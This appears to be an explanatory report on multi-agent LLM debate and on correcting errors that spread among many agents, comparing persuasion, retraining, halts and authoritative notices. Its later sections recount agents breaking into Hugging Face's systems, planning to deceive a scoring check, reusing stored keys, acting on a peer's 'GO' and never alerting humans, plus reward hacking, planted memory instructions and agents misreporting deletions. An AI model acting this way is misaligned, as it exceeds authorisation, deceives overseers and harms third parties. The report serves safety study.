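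Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of the five prompts to avoid this trade-off by telling the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name, but the prompt produced the same trade-off as the others. A model that has to answer at once has only its own answer and the group's to go on, so a prompt can change which one it favours but gives it no way to know which is right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that a reflection step mostly sent models back to their first answers, undoing good and bad revisions alike. An intervention that Hao and colleagues tried also suppressed both kinds of revision.

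The sixth method let the model work through the question before answering. In subjects where models can derive the answer, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On hard science questions and factual recall, it raised one only by lowering the other. Thinking longer lets a model redo a calculation, but not recall a date it never learned. But in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, step-by-step reasoning made models more likely to keep a wrong answer when all their peers were right.

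### Training agents to accept and resist

Training an agent to be stubborn can do even more harm than prompting it to be. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) describes a Llama 3 model trained only to resist false accounts from a group. When the group's account was correct, the model gave wrong answers to 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, a higher share than before the training. It had learned to reject the group's account even when that account matched its own answer.

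In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to do both. Two small models discussed trivia questions, and at each turn the researchers generated several replies, some accepting the other model's answer and some resisting it. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. Accepting and resisting could therefore both score well, if the reply was correct or led to correct replies.

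| Training given to Llama-3.1-70B | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion didn't help it keep its right answers, probably because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer. After the same training, the smaller Mistral-7B kept more of its right answers (65%, up from 25%) but corrected fewer of its wrong ones (22%, down from 66%).

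The researchers also paired the 70B model with a weaker 8B model. Each model answered on its own, then they took turns discussing their answers. Without the training, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model went first. Going first here meant being the first to read the other's answer and switch to it, whereas in the mazes it meant setting the coordinate scheme. Balanced training mostly removed this problem and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74%. But when the trained model went first, it still ended up 2.1 points less accurate than it had been alone.

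On commonsense questions, which the training didn't cover, the gap between the two orders shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8. The trained and untrained pairs both scored 78.5% in their better order, so the training seems to have helped mainly by raising the score in the worse order.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then looked at how a trained model decides whether to switch answers. They could predict its choice about 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the other one. How confident either message sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities works for trivia because a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce, but it may not work for a misread instruction. If training makes counting rows from the top seem natural, a driver that adopts the more plausible reading will count from the top even in a warehouse where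 rows are counted from the bottom.

### Better criticism

In the urn model of debate, an agent adds a ball for each answer it hears, whatever the reasons behind it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the model so that an agent also adds balls according to its own criticism of what it has read. If an urn holds three correct balls and two wrong ones, and the agent's criticism picks the correct answer with probability c, adding one ball changes the expected share of correct balls to

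(3 + c) / 6.

If the opinion an agent already holds is right 60% of the time, criticism helps only if it is right more often than that. The agent's accuracy rises to 63% if the criticism is right 80% of the time, but falls to 58% if the criticism is right 50% of the time.

Liu and colleagues try to raise c through training. A model writes several solutions to a maths problem, then reads two of them, usually with different answers, and solves the problem again. It earns a reward for a correct answer at either stage. They compare this with ordinary training on the same kind of problem by having five copies of Qwen3-4B debate for one round.

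| Average of four maths benchmarks | Ordinary training | Debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that went from right to wrong | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Agents that went from wrong to right | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| Majority right before debate | 52.8% | 54.2% |
| Majority right after debate | 52.9% | 57.7% |

Unlike the prompts Hussain and Nielbo tested, this training improved both kinds of revision. With the larger Qwen3-8B, debate raised the vote's score by 4.9 points after debate training but lowered it by 0.6 points after ordinary training. Some of the benchmarks are small, so single results could easily be due to chance, but the average gain from debate rose for all three trained models.

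The benefit disappeared on the easiest benchmark, where debating lowered the trained Qwen3-4B agents' score by 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that long wrong solutions crowd out short right ones. Before debate, wrong solutions averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227. Based on the formula, another possible reason is that the majority was already right 87% of the time, so criticism had to be very accurate to help.

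With more rounds of discussion, accuracy mostly rose at first and then fell. Each new answer has less influence as answers accumulate, and the agents' answers grow more alike, which makes a vote among them less useful. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) also reports that training made models more adaptable, but they still had trouble correcting their mistakes.

### Confidence that tracks correctness

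Agents can also give more weight to answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose that correct answers come with higher confidence, so that drawing a correct ball adds two more like it, while drawing a wrong ball adds only one. Starting from three correct balls and two wrong ones, the expected share of correct balls becomes

3/5 × 5/7 + 2/5 × 3/6 ≈ 0.43 + 0.20 = 0.63.

Without weighting, the share would have stayed at 0.6. It also stays at 0.6 if confidence is unrelated to correctness, so that any draw is equally likely to add one ball or two. It falls to about 0.57 if the wrong answers are the confident ones.

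Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove the general result. Suppose the urn holds A balls with a correct share of p, and the agent hears answers whose confidence adds up to W. If a share q of that confidence is behind the correct answer, the new share is

(A·p + W·q) / (A + W),

which is higher than p whenever q is. If confidence tends to be higher for correct answers, the expected share therefore rises from round to round. Agents don't need perfectly accurate confidence for this. They can all be overconfident, as long as they are more so when they are right.

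Untrained models meet this condition only weakly. Between a right and a wrong answer from Qwen2.5-7B, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training raised this to 75%. Agents also have to use each other's confidence sensibly, which they may not do by default. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models gave less weight to peers who claimed to be certain, which may be healthy suspicion. They gave up right answers 18.6% of the time when peers claimed to be certain of a wrong answer, and 22.8% of the time when peers simply stated it.

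Zhu and colleagues therefore trained agents both to state their confidence and to use the confidence other agents stated. At first, agents learned to ignore their peers and just print an answer, so the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This is a crude fix because an agent can write these words without considering anyone's argument. They also tested a way to make the first answers more varied. The table shows their results averaged over six benchmarks.

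| Five agents | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from more varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Debate now beats a vote, but only by one to three points. Some of that margin comes simply from training agents to combine answers. The agents in the last row scored about 2 points higher for Qwen and 1 point higher for Llama than agents trained to combine answers without confidence scores.

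Confidence in an answer also differs from confidence in the interpretation behind it. A warehouse driver that has never considered another way to count rows may honestly report that it is completely sure where "(2,3)" is. It would help more if the driver reported the two separately, for example that it is 95% sure of its route but only 60% sure which end the rows start from, because its partner would then know what to clear up.

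### Keeping opinions independent

Writing down an answer before the discussion prevents an agent from simply copying another's. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues needed this step even to collect their training data, because an untrained model that saw another's answer first generally adopted it, even if it would have answered differently alone. This step preserves existing disagreement but can't create it, so copies of one model may all write down the same mistake.

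More varied first answers make it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right one. Zhu and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and kept five, chosen to be as varied as possible. For Qwen, at least one of the five was right on 91% of questions, up from 79% with randomly chosen answers. But debate that started from the varied answers ended on the right one only 4.6 percentage points more often than ordinary debate did, and less than a point more often than an ordinary vote, because the agents often didn't choose the right answer when it was available. Selecting for variety also discards information about how often each answer came up, so one that came up six times in ten may end up with no more support than one that came up once.

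Using different models is another way to get variety, though their conventions can clash. Liu and colleagues tested several mixed groups, and the best got 56.9% right after debate, slightly less than five copies of the debate-trained Qwen3-4B. The mixed groups included weaker or ordinarily trained models, so this result doesn't show that variety is useless.

Sparse communication, in which each agent reads only some of its peers, slows the spread of both mistakes and corrections, so it probably helps only when agents would otherwise copy too readily. For ordinarily trained Qwen3-4B agents, debate added 2.6 points with sparse communication and 0.1 when every agent read all the others. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, sparse debate lost 1.8 points while full debate gained 0.8.

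Designers could also hide who wrote each message. Author labels swayed the agents that Batra and colleagues tested, so removing them should make agents rely more on the content. But the researchers didn't test whether anonymous discussion leads to better decisions. An agent may also recognise its own reasoning without a label.

Hiding identities could do serious harm when agents discuss what an instruction means. Suppose four drivers say that row 1 is at the bottom and the dispatcher says it is at the top. With the names removed, the dispatcher's message looks like one vote out of five, even though only the dispatcher knows what the order meant.

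### Debating only when it might help

Debate can't improve an answer that is already right, so a system can save money and avoid some harm by debating only doubtful ones. Yoa and colleagues have a single leader agent answer first, then estimate its doubt from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. If there is little doubt, the answer stands. Otherwise, a second agent challenges it, and if the leader is still unsure after revising, a third agent offers support. A final step can bring in an expert agent. Only the leader revises its answer, so the agents don't all drift towards each other.

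With Gemini-2.0-Flash on a maths benchmark, this method scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote among seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a debate among three agents scored 74.8% with 11,800. The reduction in tokens is more convincing than the gain in accuracy over the vote, which was under half a point with GPT-4.1-mini on the same benchmark.

The method's weakness is that it can let confident mistakes through. On that benchmark, 14.5% of answers in the highest confidence band were wrong, and most of those errors would be accepted without discussion. A system could instead start a debate whenever agents disagree, but this misses errors they all share, as Hao and colleagues' debates did. If several drivers confidently count from the wrong end, neither method will start a discussion.

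### Evidence from outside the conversation

Tests, tools and measurements can give agents information that none of them had, as the search results did in Pitre and colleagues' experiment, where they halved the failure rate. Suppose that talking to other drivers has left one driver 80% sure that rows count from the bottom. It goes to the cell it calls (2,3) and finds it empty. If its reading were right, the cell would be empty only 5% of the time, because the order sheet is rarely wrong. If it were wrong, this would be just another cell, and half of those are empty. The odds in favour of its reading fall from 4 to 1 to

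4 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.4 to 1,

or about 29%. One look at the shelf has outweighed the other drivers' opinions.

A check like this has to give different results under different readings. An empty cell in the middle row, for example, would reveal nothing about the numbering. The check also has to be independent of the misreading. A coding agent that misunderstands a request may write tests with the same misunderstanding, and its code will pass all of them. Agents also have to believe the result, unlike the pair in PARLEY that blamed the checking tool when it reported a difference.

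Even a good measurement may show only that something is wrong. The empty cell could mean that the driver counted from the wrong end, that the sheet was wrong, or that someone had already collected the parcel. The driver has to ask the dispatcher which cell they meant.

Outside evidence therefore matters more for a misinterpretation than for a wrong answer to an exam question, because the other drivers lack the information to work out what the dispatcher meant. Better criticism, calibrated confidence and more varied opinions may help them guess and recognize that they are guessing, but the dispatcher can settle the question in one message.

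The sender doesn't always know what a request means either. If the dispatcher is passing on a customer's request for "the blue parcel" and there are two, it can only guess which one the customer wants, so it has to ask. Sometimes the customer hasn't decided and only chooses when asked.

The driver should also ask a question that doesn't suggest an answer, such as "Which end do you count from?" If the driver asks "You count from the bottom, right?", an agreeable dispatcher may say yes and might then adopt the driver's numbering as its own. The driver should ask before the two start arguing, while the dispatcher still has its original meaning.

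How stubborn an agent should be therefore depends on who is talking and about what. The driver should defer to the dispatcher about what an order means, but not about whether a shelf is empty if its own camera shows an empty shelf. It has reason to defer to other drivers about the meaning only if they have information from the dispatcher that it lacks. The experiments on resistance and receptivity don't test this distinction, because none of the peers in them had the authority to decide what the question meant.

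## Why might persuasion fail among many agents when a single system could be retrained?

A driver that doubts its interpretation can ask the dispatcher. But once a misinterpretation has spread to a thousand drivers, someone has to correct it in all of them, and retraining looks like a much more thorough way to do that than persuasion.

1. Retraining changes the weights behind every copy of a model. All agents that run from the new weights have the correction, including those that nobody has started yet.
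2. A persuasive message changes only the contexts of the agents that read it. An agent that starts work tomorrow hasn't read it.
3. A persuaded agent still has its old weights and still reads what its unpersuaded peers write, so they can talk it back.
4. The agents may have different owners, in which case nobody may have the right, or the access, to change them all.

If all four steps hold, somebody can finish retraining a single system, but persuading a large group may never end. The third step is the least obvious, and a simple model helps show when it matters.

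### When corrected agents relapse

This model is only an illustration, and its rates are invented. Each day, a share c of the wrong agents accept a correction. Correct agents relapse at a rate of r times w, where w is the share of agents that are still wrong. The wrong share therefore changes each day by about

r·w·(1 − w) − c·w.

Epidemiologists use the same equation for infections that leave no immunity. As long as r is greater than c and some agents are wrong, w settles at

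1 − c/r.

With r = 0.5 and c = 0.2, that share is 60%, or 600 wrong drivers in a group of 1,000. Each day 120 of them accept a correction (0.2 × 600), but 120 of the 400 correct drivers relapse (0.5 × 0.6 × 400), so persuasion doesn't reduce the number who are wrong.

A single big campaign doesn't help for long. If it cuts the share who are wrong to 10% but leaves the two rates unchanged, that share climbs back to 28% after five days, 48% after ten and 59% after twenty. The share falls to zero only if c is at least as large as r. Even if the campaign misses just one driver, the error has only a 40% chance of dying out before it spreads again.

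Retraining therefore has a lasting effect only if it lowers r. If it corrects every driver but leaves them as easy to mislead as before, one leftover error can undo it, just as it can undo the campaign. If the new weights instead make drivers ask the dispatcher before adopting a peer's numbering, and this cuts r to 0.15, the error dies out with no more persuasion than before.

The model probably overestimates how easily a few wrong agents can spread an error, because agents that follow majorities, like those De Marzo and colleagues studied, tend to return to a correct majority. For the same reason, it probably underestimates how hard it is to correct a group that is mostly wrong.

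### What it takes to retrain a model

Correction is simplest when the developer already has good weights to restore. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. Within days, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions and then, over about 24 hours, restored the previous version, without having to persuade each copy separately.

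However, new training had caused the fault. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. So retraining can spread a new fault as quickly as a correction.

If every earlier version has the fault too, the developer must work out what caused it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says outside investigators need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

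OpenAI did some of this work after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training had also rewarded some of the agents' cheating. More training on the same tasks could well have made the model worse.

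Retraining can also make a model pass tests without fixing its behavior in actual work. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. After safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved.

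Retraining can be the wrong way to correct a misread instruction, even when it works. An update that teaches every driver to count rows from the top fixes the error in some warehouses and creates the same error in others. Retraining is better suited to teaching a general habit, such as asking how the rows are numbered, than a fact about one building.

### What new weights leave behind

Retraining a model also doesn't erase the notes that agents have stored. Techno-Science describes a 2026 test in which researchers ran eight simulated worlds for 16 days, each with ten agents that could use tools, message each other and store memories. They planted malicious instructions and false information, and exposed agents' private memories to other agents. None of the eight worlds withstood all three attacks.

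Some agents recognised that the planted content was dangerous and warned their neighbours, but kept interacting with it. Some malicious instructions ended up in the agents' memories. In one case, agents consulted a planted address again about 46 hours later, so someone checking right after the attack could have concluded that it was over. The researchers designed these worlds to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

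Nobody retrained the agents in that test, but a retrained agent would still read its saved notes. Switching to another model may not help much either. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents saved planted notes in about 98% of trials and acted on them in about 60%, and the rates were high for every model tested.

Two events around the Hugging Face break-in suggest that neither clearing stored messages nor retraining is enough alone. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the storage system its agents had been using to leave each other messages, which erased them. By July 8, agents had set up a new message board, because clearing the old one hadn't changed the weights. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI hadn't trained that model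 as a remedy, so this wasn't a test of retraining, but it shows that stored material can outlast a change of model.

The relapse model can include stored notes. Suppose retraining has cut r to 0.1, so a correction rate of 0.2 would normally eliminate the error. If 2% of the correct agents also relapse each day because they read an old note, about 15% of the group stays wrong indefinitely. Deleting the notes would let that share fall to zero.

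### Number, variety and ownership

A thousand agents may all run on one model. Their number is then no obstacle to retraining, because a single update can reach them all.

The drawback is that agents running on the same model also share its faults. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models failing on the same inputs. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of misreading a new kind of order. If 1,000 drivers run on one model, there is a 10% chance that all of them misread it. If they are split evenly across ten models whose faults are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one model misreads the order, but almost no chance that all ten do. On average, 100 drivers misread the order in either case.

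With ten models, errors are therefore more common but usually smaller, and the drivers' disagreement gives somebody a reason to check. But several models may need to be diagnosed and updated separately, and a fix that works among copies of one model may fail in a mixed group. In a 15-day simulation by the company Emergence AI, agents running on Claude committed no recorded violence among themselves, but Verdict reports that they began using intimidation and theft when they shared a world with agents running on other models. The figures in Emergence AI's *Emergence World* come from one representative run of each world, although the company says the broad pattern was consistent across several runs.

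It also matters who runs the agents. In the table, "owner" means whoever runs an agent and controls its instructions and notes. The model's developer is often a different company.

| 1,000 agents | Who can change the weights | What one update reaches |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one owner that also developed it | The owner | Every agent |
| Ten models, one owner | Up to ten developers | The agents on one model |
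| One model on its developer's servers, 50 owners | The developer | Every agent, but not the owners' instructions or notes |
| One downloadable model, 50 owners | Each owner | Only the agents whose owners install it |
| Ten models, 50 owners | Many parties | A small part of the group |

Increasing the number of agents from 100 to 1,000 makes little difference to retraining. It makes persuasion harder, because the minority needed to change a group's view grows with the group, and it makes clearing the agents' notes harder, because there are more to search. With a greater variety of models, developers have more faults to diagnose. The number of owners determines whether anyone can stop all the agents, clear their notes and give them the same instructions. I think ownership matters most in an emergency, because a single owner can do all three without waiting for the models to be retrained.

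Still, an error can disappear without every owner's help. Suppose one owner retrains a share a of the agents so that they no longer relapse, and leaves them in the conversation. They make it less likely that the other agents will meet a wrong one, much as vaccinated people protect their neighbours. The share of all agents that stay wrong then becomes

1 − c/r − a.

| Share of agents retrained | Share of all agents still wrong |
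|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 60% or more | 0% |

An owner of 600 of the 1,000 drivers could therefore end the error without the other owners' permission. But if it simply withdrew its drivers, the other 400 would meet only each other, and 60% of them would stay wrong.

Separate ownership slows the spread of bad corrections as well as good ones, so letting one owner change everybody's agents isn't always desirable. A company whose drivers count from the bottom may be right about its own warehouse, and another company's correction would make those drivers wrong.

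### One operator in July 2026

The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on more than one model but had only one operator. Some cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue, but persuasion sometimes restrained them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an agent that asked its peers whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed. Other agents refused to take part in the attack. But about 700 joined it, and METR found none that tried to alert a human.

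Persuasion could also override a correct judgement. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation.

The agents also shared a factual error. They had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but after reading a published paper, they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found those answers. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting their answers. Instead, they exchanged tens of thousands of messages, many about how to get past this check by deception. They couldn't correct the error by pooling what they knew, because none of them knew how OpenAI had set up the test.

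Activity fell mainly because agents stopped running. Early on July 12, a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13.

OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. A security alert on July 19 led it to investigate and then stop the tests, and by July 23 it had locked down the weights of the main group of models. According to OpenAI, it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and its derivatives on July 25, but found and shut down one more version on July 29. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for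 two weeks* (2026) reports that the company also paused some of its other training.

Because a single operator owned all the agents, it could halt them completely, but finding every version took ten days from the alert and almost two months from the first sighting of the messages.

Even recognising the incident would have been harder with several operators. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. The two companies connected their investigations on July 20, when they found they had traced the same stolen credentials. If the agents had belonged to five companies, each might have seen only its own part of the activity, and none would have had the authority to stop the others' agents.

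Suppose each of five operators runs a fifth of the agents and has an 80% chance of acting within a day. If they decide independently, the chance that all five act in time is only 33% (0.8⁵). That is a serious problem if the agents are attacking somebody, because one operator's agents may be enough to continue the attack. But if the agents have misinterpreted something and the rates used earlier apply, it is enough for three operators to correct their agents and leave them running, and the chance that at least three act in time is 94%. Real operators probably don't decide independently, since they may all be waiting for the same information.

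Retraining can be too slow when a behavior spreads among many agents. In the hours after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. No developer could have diagnosed the fault, retrained the model and tested it in that time, so only responses that didn't require new weights would have been useful.

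### Between persuasion and retraining

The quickest of these is to halt the agents. This requires neither a diagnosis nor the agents' agreement, and it stops an error from spreading and doing more harm. OpenAI now expects the staff who respond to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But a halt also stops useful work, and it doesn't correct the error. If 600 of 1,000 drivers are wrong when their owner stops them, the same 600 will still be wrong when they restart.

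The owner can use the halt to clear the agents' memories but must find every copy of the wrong reading, and some copies may be outside the owner's control. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* includes a case where agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Deleting notes from such places may require the hosting company's help.

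Letting agents do the deleting is also risky. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) documents a two-week test in which some agents reported deleting data that was still accessible. The owner should therefore inspect the storage itself, and do so again some days later. Clearing all of a driver's notes also erases the corrections in them.

A less destructive option is an authoritative notice, which adds the correct interpretation to every agent's instructions. In the warehouse, the owner could write, "Rows count from the top. This replaces any other numbering in your notes." Like a peer's message, the notice changes only the context. But the owner can give it to all current agents at once, add it for agents that start later, and make each agent reread it at the start of every task.

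A model can behave very differently without new weights. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. It changed both together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. Retraining has much of its advantage over persuasion because one party can apply it to every copy, and a single owner can also send a notice to every copy.

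A notice might also have helped in July if it had told agents that some tasks might be impossible and that stopping was acceptable. Fewer agents might then have gone looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification in such cases.

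Agents must be able to tell a real notice from a forged one. The agents that Shapira describes sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners, and the July agent accepted "GO" from a peer. Asking other agents to vouch for a notice doesn't solve this. In a Microsoft study of a network of agents that each acted for a different person, an attacker could use a trusted agent's reputation to spread a false claim, and could also take over the way agents checked each other's claims. It is safer for the owner's software to put the notice in a part of the context that other agents can't write to.

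No single owner can do that for another company's agents, but several owners could set up a shared incident channel where people at one company can warn the others and ask them to act. A useful warning would name the models involved, describe the error so that others can search for it, and list where the agents stored material. It would also name someone who can confirm the correct reading, since the company that sends the warning may itself have misread the instruction. With such a channel, Hugging Face and OpenAI might have compared the stolen credentials on July 16 instead of July 20.

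The companies that own the agents would have to agree in advance on who can send a warning and which warnings require an immediate halt. Otherwise they would have to negotiate during the incident while their agents continued to influence each other. If each company can decide for itself whether to halt, some may refuse because their agents seem to be working normally or because stopping would cost them money. If one company can halt everyone's agents, a mistaken warning could stop them all.
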